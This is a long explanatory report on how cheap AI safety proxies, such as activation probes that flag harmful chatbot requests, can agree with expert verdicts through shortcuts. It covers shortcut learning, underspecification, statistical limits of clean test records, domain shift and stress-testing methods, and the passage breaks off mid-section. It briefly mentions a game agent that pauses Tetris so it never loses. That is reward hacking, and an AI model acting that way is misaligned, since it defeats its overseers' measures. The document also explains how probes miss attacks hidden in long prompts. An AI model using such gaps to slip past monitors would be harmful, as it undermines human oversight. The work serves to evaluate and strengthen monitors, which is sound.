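# When a cheap safety proxy agrees with its target through a shortcut

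## What does it mean for a safety proxy to agree through a shortcut?

A safety proxy is a cheap measurement that stands in for a slow or expensive judgement about the safety of an AI system. A panel of experts may need an hour to decide whether one request to a chatbot is harmful, and no company can convene a panel for each of the millions of requests it handles. The company instead builds a quicker measurement, checks it against the panel's judgements on a sample of requests, and relies on it if the two match. But they may match only because the proxy responds to some feature that accompanied harm in the sample. The proxy then fails on harmful requests that lack the feature and harmless requests that have it. Machine-learning researchers call this general problem shortcut learning, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists several other names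 for it, including "Clever Hans behaviour".

Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests to its chatbot. A panel of experts labels 600 requests, 300 as harmful and 300 as harmless. The company also trains a probe, a small classifier that works on the chatbot's internal activity, using other requests from the same sources. The probe agrees with the panel on all 600, but nobody has checked where the requests came from. The harmful requests all come from one collection, whose writers began every request with "Give instructions for". The harmless ones come from ordinary chat logs, and none of them begins that way. A probe that responds only to the opening words would score 600 out of 600, and so would a probe that responds to harm.

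The example is simplified, but it is close to real cases. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes for harmful requests relied largely on phrasing and trigger words, even though they were almost perfectly accurate on familiar datasets.

### Probes and their scores

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own long list of numbers, its activations, which encode what the model has computed about that token in its context. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind of probe. It takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of a request's n tokens at one layer, multiplies each by the same list of weights w, and averages the results:

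score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A standard function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the request if that number is above a chosen threshold. Training adjusts w until the outputs fit the labels on a set of examples. The procedure doesn't specify which features of a request the probe should use.

Probes are attractive because the chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the multiplication. A second language model that reads every request can double the computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) put the computational saving at six orders of magnitude for probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. The findings of Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of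 its Gemini model.

Since a probe produces a score, its accuracy depends on where its users set the threshold. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC). *ROC and AUC*, from Google's machine-learning course, explains it as the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases at a given threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when the threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

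### Outputs and grounds

The running example contains four things that are easy to confuse. The target property is what the company wants to know, which is whether a request is harmful. The costly verdict is the panel's ruling on that question, and the panel can be wrong. The safety proxy is the probe. Its grounds are the features of a request that raise or lower its score.

The usual test compares the proxy's outputs with the target's verdicts, but not the reasons behind them. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language, but careful examination showed that he was following slight changes in the questioner's face. He could no longer answer when he couldn't see it. His answers had matched those of someone who understood the questions, but he had reached them in a different way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a "same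 strategy assumption" behind such mistakes, in which people who see human-like performance tend to infer a human-like method. The panel in the example considers what a person could do with the answer to a request, but a probe with the same outputs may not.

The opening words are a cue, a feature that accompanied the target property in the tested cases but neither causes it nor is part of it. A decision rule that relies on a cue is a shortcut, and shortcut agreement occurs when a shortcut makes the proxy match the verdict it stands in for. Exposing it requires a separating case, on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Two examples are "Give instructions for baking rye bread" and a harmful request phrased as a polite question, neither of which the company tested.

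| | Opens with "Give instructions for" | Opens some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 tested; both rules flag them | None tested; only the intended rule would flag them |
| Harmless | None tested; only the shortcut would flag them | 300 tested; neither rule flags them |

Kramár and colleagues deliberately included cases close to the table's lower left cell, which they call hard negatives. These are harmless requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a request to explain the 2017 Equifax breach. The simple averaging probe raised false alarms on 11.41% of short hard negatives, against 1.05% of ordinary short requests. We shouldn't attribute the whole gap to cues, because some of these requests are simply hard to judge. The false alarm rate also rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads the request itself, from 0.3% to 14.09%.

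Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on the task. The survey uses the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If the task is to judge by the bird, water in the background is a cue, but if the task were to judge by habitat, the water would be the right feature to use. The survey also distinguishes cues by origin. Waterbirds appear on water more often in the world, so that correlation will probably keep holding for most cases and fail for the exceptions. A photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone gathered them, and the opening words in the running example are the same kind of accident. Such a correlation can vanish altogether when the company starts to take requests from somewhere else.

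Such a difference between the population the tested cases came from and the population the proxy is used on is called a distribution shift. A shift can break even a proxy that relies on no cue. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code, probably because one harmful sentence hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the team used the peak of a running average instead of the overall mean, a linear probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the weights had evidently picked up something useful that the overall mean obscured. However, the probe now raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts.

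Researchers have not settled on a definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find two other definitions in the literature, one based on non-causal correlation with the label and the other on brittleness under adversarial changes. The definition of a cue given above is closest to the causal one. If a rule is a shortcut because it fails, nobody can identify it as one until it has failed, and the diluted probe might count as one too. If what a rule relies on makes it a shortcut, a probe that responds to opening words is already using one when it scores perfectly, and someone who could inspect what the probe relies on might discover this before it fails.

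### Many rules with the same score

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data they work on. Most conceivable rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new data from the same source, typically because they rely on peculiarities of the training examples. Others work on both, and these include the intended rule as well as shortcuts. Telling the intended rule from the shortcuts requires testing on data from a different source.

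Their illustration is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. They had meant it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. Testing a probe on the 600 requests in the running example is limited in the same way. It would expose a probe that had memorised its training requests, but it can't show whether a probe detects harm or only opening words.

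D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give this situation a formal statement. Let P be the distribution that the training data come from, and let ℓ be a loss, a penalty for each wrong answer. The risk of a rule f is its expected penalty on a case X with label Y from that distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

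A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, is underspecified if it could return many rules with nearly the same low risk. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of these rules F*. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified, since many pairs of numbers solve it. This is a problem when the rules in F* behave differently on data from outside P, because a procedure that selects by score alone may return any of them. In the team's experiments, changing only the random seed changed which rule the procedure returned.

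In the running example, if each disagreement with the panel adds a penalty of 1, the opening-words rule and the harm rule both have a risk of zero. Their risk is zero on the 600 requests and also on the entire distribution, as long as the company keeps drawing from the same collection and chat logs.

Li and colleagues measure reliance on a cue using two sets of paired cases. In one set, the pairs differ in the cue and match in the intended feature. In the other, they match in the cue and differ in the intended feature. For each set, they compare how often the model gives both members of a pair the same answer with how often both members have the same label. They calculate a "shortcut bias" from the difference, which is 1 for a probe that relies only on opening words and 0 for one that relies only on harm. The company cannot calculate this because any two of its 600 requests either match in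 both opening words and harm or differ in both, so it has no pairs for either set.

### When the cue improves the score

In the running example, a correct rule scores as well as the shortcut, but nothing favors choosing it over the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call the result an underspecified failure. They contrast it with structural failure, where the cue contains information about the verdict that the relevant features lack. The best-scoring rule then has to use the cue, and a rule that relies only on the relevant features scores lower.

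Their example comes from dermatology. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion with a violet surgical marker. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so a network trained to get the best score on such photographs should use it. In the intended use, the network would help make the diagnosis, and the ink might not be there.

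*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct test on a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network mistook 17 of the benign moles for melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, that number fell to 3.

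The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which on its own would have suggested a slightly worse detector. AUC depends only on how lesions rank against one another, and every lesion in the marked set had ink around it. A cue that raises all the scores together leaves the ranking largely intact but makes classifications at a fixed threshold unreliable.

It is less certain how the network came to respond to ink. The study suggests only that a predominance of ink in the melanoma training pictures "may have" caused it. There is also some reason to doubt that the failure was structural. The AUC reached 0.993 on the cropped pictures, so for these lesions the skin alone held nearly all the information the network needed. Settling the matter would require checking whether ink in the training pictures predicted the diagnosis beyond what the skin showed.

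The running example becomes a structural case if the panel can read each user's earlier messages but the probe sees only the latest request. The panel would rule some innocent-looking requests harmful, and if these too came from the collection, the opening words would predict rulings that could not be worked out from what the request asks. A probe that judged on the right grounds would then sometimes disagree with the panel, so the company should worry about a probe that never did. Retraining on the same data would not help, because a higher score would mean heavier use of the opening words. The company would have to change the data or give the probe the earlier messages. In the original example, a sound rule scores as well as the shortcut, and the company lacks only a way to select it.

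### A change of cases is enough

Discussions of proxies often focus on Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. They also treat this as a shortcut, one in the reward. In this case, optimising for the measure led the algorithm to exploit the gap between the measure and its purpose.

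A proxy that agrees with its target through a shortcut can fail even without such pressure. Suppose the company in the running example sells its chatbot to a chain of cookery schools, whose students often type "Give instructions for". The probe flags their harmless requests. It misses a harmful request from someone who has never heard of the probe and happens to phrase it as an ordinary sentence. Neither the students nor this person tried to influence the score. Keeping the probe secret and never training the chatbot against it are sensible precautions against gaming, but they would not prevent these errors.

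## How much does agreement on every tested case prove?

A perfect record does limit how often a proxy can disagree with the costly verdict. Suppose the company tests its probe on n requests, each an independent random draw from one population, and the probe disagrees with the panel on a share p of that population. The chance of seeing no disagreement on one request is 1 − p, and the chance of seeing none on all n is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to ask for the largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

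(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,000 this gives about 0.3%, and for the 600 requests in the running example about 0.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a simpler version, 3/n, which works for n above 30. They offer it as a reminder to surgeons who report a series of operations with no complications.

The figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 1,000 tests would show no disagreements. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use such limits in later calculations to be conservative may get worse answers. They recommend starting with an explicit prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test, and using the whole updated distribution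 in later calculations. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the expected disagreement rate after 1,000 clean tests is 1 in 1,002, about a third of the limit.

Even a 0.3% disagreement rate may be a lot, since a chatbot with a million requests a day could have 3,000 disagreements a day without exceeding it. If harmful requests are rare, the overall limit is also a poor guide to how often the probe misses them. Suppose only five of 1,000 randomly chosen requests are harmful and the probe catches all five. The same formula with n = 5 gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of harmful requests it misses.

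### When the population changes

The calculation covers only requests from the population that the company sampled. D'Amour and colleagues describe this kind of test as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. To apply the result to another population, the company needs to know how different the two populations are.

Sort requests into types, and let M be the largest factor by which any type is more common in use than in testing. Suppose also that the probe and the panel treat a given type the same way wherever it turns up. Each type's contribution to the disagreement rate can then grow by a factor of M at most, so the whole rate can too:

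disagreement rate in use ≤ M × disagreement rate in the tested population

After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3% for M = 1 and 30% for M = 100. From about M = 334, it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. To lower the limit to 1% at M = 100, the company would need about 30,000 clean tests, which would take about 30,000 hours of expert time if the panel spends an hour on each request.

The limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every disagreement falls on the type whose share grows most. With a shortcut, something close to that can happen. In a variant of the running example, harmless requests opening with "Give instructions for" make up one in 2,000 of the tested population and one in 20 of the requests from the cookery schools. A probe that responds only to the opening words disagrees with the panel only on these requests, so its disagreement rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.05%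 on the tested population to 5% on the schools' requests.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes a standard correction for such shifts, which multiplies the penalty on each tested case by the ratio of that case's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. If the proxy agrees with its target on every tested case, every penalty is zero and the correction changes nothing. The ratio is also usually unknown, and the paper notes that corrections based on an estimate of it can be fragile even when the shift looks minor.

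The problem is worse in the original example, where the tested population contains no harmless requests with the telltale opening, so no finite M exists. Statisticians call this a lack of positivity, meaning that some cases that matter had no chance of appearing in the data. D'Amour and colleagues identify underspecified failure with exactly this condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof that nothing can be learned about such cases from the tests alone. If the tested population never reaches some region, there can be two worlds whose correct labels differ inside that region and match everywhere else. Both worlds produce the same test data, so any method that uses only those data returns the same rule in both and must be wrong about the region in at least one.

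More testing from the same sources therefore can't show how the proxy behaves in the untested region, whether the company tests 600 requests or 600,000. The company can still work out the most disagreement this region could add by counting how much of its traffic falls there. For opening words, that takes only a simple text search. If the share is 5%, the region can add at most five percentage points to the disagreement rate.

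### A bound with a term that nobody can check cheaply

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a more general limit that does not need M to be finite. Let S be the source population, which supplied the labelled cases, and T the target population, where the rule will be used. For every rule h in a class H of candidate rules, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

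ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on the source population, which the company has already paid the panel to measure. The middle term, half of d, compares the two populations using pairs of rules in H. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of cases in S and some fraction in T, and half of d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in H can achieve.

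Let the class H contain only the harm rule, which always matches the panel, and the opening-words rule. The two never disagree on the 600 requests or on the population they came from. At the cookery schools they disagree on 5% of requests, so half of d is 5%. λ is zero because the harm rule is right in both places. The bound is therefore 0 + 5% + 0 for both rules. This equals the opening-words rule's actual error rate at the cookery schools, but it is far too high for the harm rule, which makes no errors. Because the bound covers every rule in the class at once, the company can use it to learn that a shift is dangerous, but not whether its own probe is at risk.

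The company could estimate d without consulting the panel, because d depends only on how the rules' answers compare with each other. For realistic classes, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The better it does, the further apart the populations are. They tried a version of this on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing, where the task was to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. More distant source domains led to higher error on clothing reviews. But the estimate was a lower limit on d, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half. We should therefore use the result to judge which shifts are worse, but not to guarantee a limit on error.

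Estimating λ requires the correct answers on target cases, which for a safety proxy means expensive new verdicts from the panel. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these answers to estimate λ accurately would have little need for a rule from elsewhere. They set λ aside in their experiment because words of praise mean much the same in a review of a novel and a review of a frying pan. A company might make the same assumption about harm, often reasonably. But the assumption would be wrong if the chatbot were deployed at a school for locksmiths, where the panel would approve questions about opening locks that it had ruled harmful when they came from the general public. No rule based only on the request can be right in both places. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that bringing the two populations closer together may not be enough when no rule does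 well on both.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no method can avoid the need for λ without seeing labelled target cases. Their simplest example uses points spaced evenly along a line. The source population is every other point, all labelled 0, and the target population is the points in between, all labelled 1. Each candidate rule cuts the line at some place and assigns 1 to everything on the left. Any such rule assigns 1 to almost the same share of both populations, and no point is labelled differently in the two populations, yet the rule that is best on the source is wrong on nearly all of the target. The example is artificial, but it shows that a perfect record on the source may not carry over to the target, even when the unlabelled target cases look familiar.

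### The few tests that count

A perfect record can also be weak evidence when the population hasn't changed at all. Go back to the version of the example in which one request in 2,000 is a separating case. The chance that 1,000 random tests include none is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

A probe that relies entirely on opening words would therefore have a 61% chance of a perfect score. The company would need about 6,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one separating case.

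The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the hypotheses are that the probe follows the harm rule and that it follows the opening-words rule. Both rules give the same answer on a request that isn't a separating case, so the ratio is 1. Ratios multiply across requests, so the combined ratio for a thousand such requests is also 1.

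Now suppose that 5% of results on separating cases come out the wrong way for unrelated reasons, such as a slip by the panel. A probe that follows the harm rule will agree with the panel on 95% of these cases, while one that follows the opening words will agree on 5%. Agreement on one separating case therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19 in favour of the harm rule, and agreement on three independent ones gives 19³, or about 6,900. Someone who began by thinking the shortcut ten times as likely as the harm rule would then favour the harm rule by nearly 700 to 1.

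By comparison, agreement on all of 1,000 random requests has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 if nobody checked which of them were separating cases. It would take roughly 6,000 random agreements to match one agreement on a chosen separating case.

But the large ratio applies only to this pair of rules. A probe that responds to the length of a request might happen to get the same three cases right, and those agreements would then be no evidence of whether the probe uses length or harm.

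D'Amour and colleagues describe a simple epidemic model in which infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. More early case counts give a more precise estimate of β − 1/D but hardly help to choose between the pairs. The forecasts diverge later, when people who can still catch the disease become scarce. In the team's simulation, two sets of values that fitted the early data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart.

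### Why a thousand requests may be far fewer tests

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but collected requests seldom are. Suppose that 20 writers produced 1,000 test requests, each filling in their own template 50 times. If the template determines whether the probe agrees with the panel, the company has made 20 independent observations, not 1,000. The upper limit on the disagreement rate across templates like these is then 14% instead of 0.3%.

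The same goes for separating cases. Three of them from one writer may share an accidental feature that makes the probe right for the wrong reason, or a phrasing that misleads the panel the same way each time. In the extreme case, the first result determines the other two, so the joint likelihood ratio is 19 instead of 6,900.

All 300 harmful requests in the running example come from one collection, so they might count as only a single observation about harmful requests from other collections. For n = 1, the formula gives a limit of 95%. Researchers can account for this by counting collections instead of requests. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, for example, they train a detector on all the collections but one and test it on the one left out.

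### Crossing the cue with the property

If separating cases provide nearly all the evidence, the company should find or write some. The simplest plan is to test both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the opening words suspected of being the cue. The table shows the answers that four possible rules would give, including two that combine harm with the cue.

| The probe flags a request if it is or has… | Harmful, telltale opening | Harmful, other opening | Harmless, telltale opening | Harmless, other opening |
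|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| the telltale opening | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| both | flag | pass | pass | pass |
| either | flag | flag | flag | pass |

The company's 600 requests fall only in the outer columns, where all four rules agree. To tell the rules apart, it needs requests from both inner columns. If it tested only harmless requests with the telltale opening, it would not detect a probe that flags only harmful requests with that opening, and that probe misses every harmful request that opens differently. If it tested only harmful requests with other openings, it would not detect a probe that flags any request with either feature.

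With equal numbers in the four groups, the opening words no longer predict the verdict, so the pure shortcut scores 50% and each mixed rule 75%. Reporting the groups separately is still better, because a probe that relies only slightly on the opening words might fail on a few requests in one group, and an average over all four would dilute those failures. If the probe is correct on all of 100 independent requests in a group, that limits its disagreement rate in that group to about 3%.

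The number of groups grows quickly if the company suspects several cues and wants to test every combination. Ten yes-or-no cues, together with harm, give 2,048 groups. Varying one cue at a time requires far fewer groups but can miss a probe that responds only to a combination of cues. Filling the empty groups can also introduce a new cue. If one employee writes all the harmless requests with the telltale opening, and all of them are about baking, a probe that treats kitchen vocabulary as a sign of harmlessness will pass the test.

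### What stress tests can exclude

D'Amour and colleagues call an evaluation of a model's behaviour on specially designed inputs a stress test. They describe stratified, shifted and contrastive versions, which differ in how much work they take and in what a good result rules out.

A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and compares performance across the parts. It needs no new verdicts, and equally good results can rule out a large difference in accuracy between, say, short and long requests. But it can use only the combinations the set already contains. If the company divided its 600 requests by their opening words, one part would contain only harmful requests and the other only harmless ones. The probe would score 100% on both, whichever rule it followed.

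In a shifted test, the researchers change the population in a specific way and measure average performance again. They may apply the same alteration to every case, such as adding noise to photographs, or gather new cases by a different method. The company could rephrase every request as a question. If the probe still did well, it couldn't be relying heavily on anything the rephrasing removed, including features nobody had thought to list. If it did badly, the company couldn't tell from the average which of the many changes was responsible. New cases also need new verdicts, unless the alteration clearly leaves the old ones valid.

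A model's original score may predict little about its score on shifted data, as D'Amour and colleagues found with models that estimate the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so a model can use one in place of another from the same cluster with almost no effect on its score. The team built 1,000 models that used different variants from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

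In a contrastive test, researchers change one feature of an individual input, keep the rest the same, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The company could take a harmless question about bread, rewrite it to begin with "Give instructions for", and compare the probe's scores. Since the new wording doesn't make the request harmful, the panel doesn't have to judge it, and the company can test thousands of pairs. The company can also detect score changes too small to cross the threshold. If the scores hardly change, it can rule out a substantial effect of that edit on requests like those it tried. The result doesn't extend to other edits, and it depends on the edit changing nothing else, such as the request's length or abruptness.

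### Spending verdicts where the candidates disagree

Stratified and contrastive tests require naming a suspected cue in advance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a way to find separating cases without doing so. The method starts with labelled cases that fit several rules and unlabelled cases from the population where the rule will be used. It trains several rules that fit the labelled cases but give different answers on the unlabelled ones, then collects verdicts on the cases where the rules differ most.

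In the first stage, one neural network computes features of each case, and several small output layers, called heads, turn the features into separate answers. Training adjusts the network to reduce a sum of three penalties:

- each head's errors on the labelled cases
- the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled cases, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's
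- an optional penalty on any head whose answers on the unlabelled cases depart too far from an expected proportion of each label

The penalty on errors keeps every head consistent with the known verdicts, and the mutual information penalty pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another and simply give the opposite answer on every unlabelled case. The mutual information penalty penalises such a pair, since each head's answer determines the other's. The optional penalty prevents a head from differing in a useless way, such as by giving every unlabelled case the same label.

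In the second stage, the method ranks the unlabelled cases by how far apart the heads' answers are. A person labels a few cases at the top of the list, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. The experiments normally used two heads and 16 labels. Lee and colleagues also tried labelling cases at random, which needed more labels because all the heads give the same answer on many random cases.

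Their experiments include the kind of perfect match this report is about. They altered the standard bird dataset so that every waterbird in the labelled pictures was on water and every landbird on land, which made the background as good a guide as the bird. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The method reached 82.4%. An ordinary pair of separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using the second stage alone to choose between such a pair raised this only to 36.0%, probably because both networks had learned the background and there was no better candidate to choose with a handful of labels. In tests with different numbers of labels, the method did better with four labels from the new population than two retraining methods did with 128.

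The method does not always work so well. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for a rival whose settings the researchers had chosen using labels for the groups at risk. Without those labels, the rival's accuracy fell to 40.6%, so which method does better depends on whether group labels are available for choosing the settings.

To use the method, the company would train a two-headed probe on the 600 labelled requests and a large batch of unlabelled requests from the cookery schools. If one head came to follow harm and the other the opening words, "Give instructions for baking rye bread" would rise to the top of the list of disagreements, and the panel could decide in an afternoon which head to use. Success is more doubtful where separating cases are rare. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, each image joined a digit to a picture of a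 vehicle. The digits and vehicles were uncorrelated in the unlabelled images, so about half of those images were separating cases. At a rate of one in 2,000, a batch of 50,000 requests would contain only about 25, and the heads might diverge on many other features first.

A simpler version of the idea needs no special training. The company can run its probe alongside a second detector of a different kind and send the panel the requests on which they disagree. It shouldn't report the error rate on these requests as the probe's error rate in use, because it chose only requests where the detectors disagreed. To estimate the error rate in use, it still needs a random sample of requests.

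### Cues that no available case varies

These tests all depend on variation that somebody supplied. The company must suspect the cue before it can fill a two-by-two table or write a matched pair. A shifted test covers only what the shift happened to change. *Diversify and Disambiguate* can find a cue that nobody suspected, but only if the unlabelled cases include some that have the cue without the property, or the property without the cue.

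Suppose all the harmful requests the company can obtain, old and new, come from people it paid to write them. Paid writers may state a harmful purpose more plainly than someone who really has one. If the probe responds to that plainness, it will still pass when the company changes the opening words, rephrases the requests with their purpose intact, or adds a second collection by other paid writers. Two heads trained on these requests could both rely on the plainness and agree on every case. In that case, the panel would never receive a request that could show this reliance.

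## Why does a trained proxy settle on a shortcut?

Training a neural network usually starts with random weights. For each batch of labelled examples, the training program calculates how changing each weight would affect the errors, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Once the errors have almost gone, the weights change little. If a probe in the running example has learned to respond to the opening words, it classifies every training request correctly, so further training does little to make it respond to harm instead.

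Many rules can fit the training data. The one a run ends with depends partly on chance factors, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two probes trained on the same data may follow different rules. It also depends on which features the network can learn easily, which helps explain why so many runs end with a shortcut.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues fitted their epidemic model by small corrections of this kind, and their starting value of D determined which of the equally good pairs of β and D they ended with. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information. For example, the course of the infection in patients helps to fix D, and patterns of contact between people help to fix β.

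A conventional selection method may be no safer than random selection. In the team's study of eye pressure, a standard method of choosing genetic variants did slightly better than random selection on British participants and no better on the others.

The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on deliberately damaged versions of the same photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives average accuracy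 in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Luck explains the differences between copies but not the fall in the average scores, since all the copies did worse on damaged pictures. On pixelated pictures, a ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would score about 25%, and one two standard deviations below it about 15%, though their scores on ordinary pictures might be almost identical. Scores on ordinary pictures did little or nothing to predict which copies would do best on damaged ones. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, where the spread for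 ResNet-50 was only about twice that on ordinary pictures.

These tests show that the copies differ, but not which features they use. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested for a particular shortcut. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies shared pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On the standard test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of examples on average.

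In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another is usually implied by it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The diagnostic set, HANS, includes pairs for which this check fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On all the pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

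D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pretrained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The standard scores again fell within about one percentage point. Their rank correlation with HANS scores was 0.07, so picking the copy with the best standard score would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, so when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else pretrained, chance in that pretraining can affect whether the result relies on the shortcut.

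More training may not correct an unlucky run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies, those that used syntax and those that used word overlap lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. Small changes that each reduce the error would not move a copy from one basin to the other.

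D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, using three network designs with five seeds each. The versions scored similarly on ordinary records, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the records reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker used for the diagnosis, in the morning, and order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring.

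The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. This shows that the seed affected how much each version relied on these signals. The experiment doesn't fully separate routine from physiology, because kidney function itself varies over the day and the deleted tests carry some medical information.

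### A preference for simple features

In some of McCoy and colleagues' tests, almost no copies of the model learned the intended rule. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no copy scored above 4% on rejecting the reversed claim that the senators helped the managers. If the seed alone decided between the intended rule and the shortcut, we would expect a fair number of copies to learn the intended rule, so something else made the shortcut much more likely.

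One possible reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to produce simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify cases as well as possible with it. A linear feature needs one piece, because all positive cases lie on one side of a line and all negative ones on the other. In a "slab" feature, positive and negative cases alternate in bands, so five bands need four pieces.

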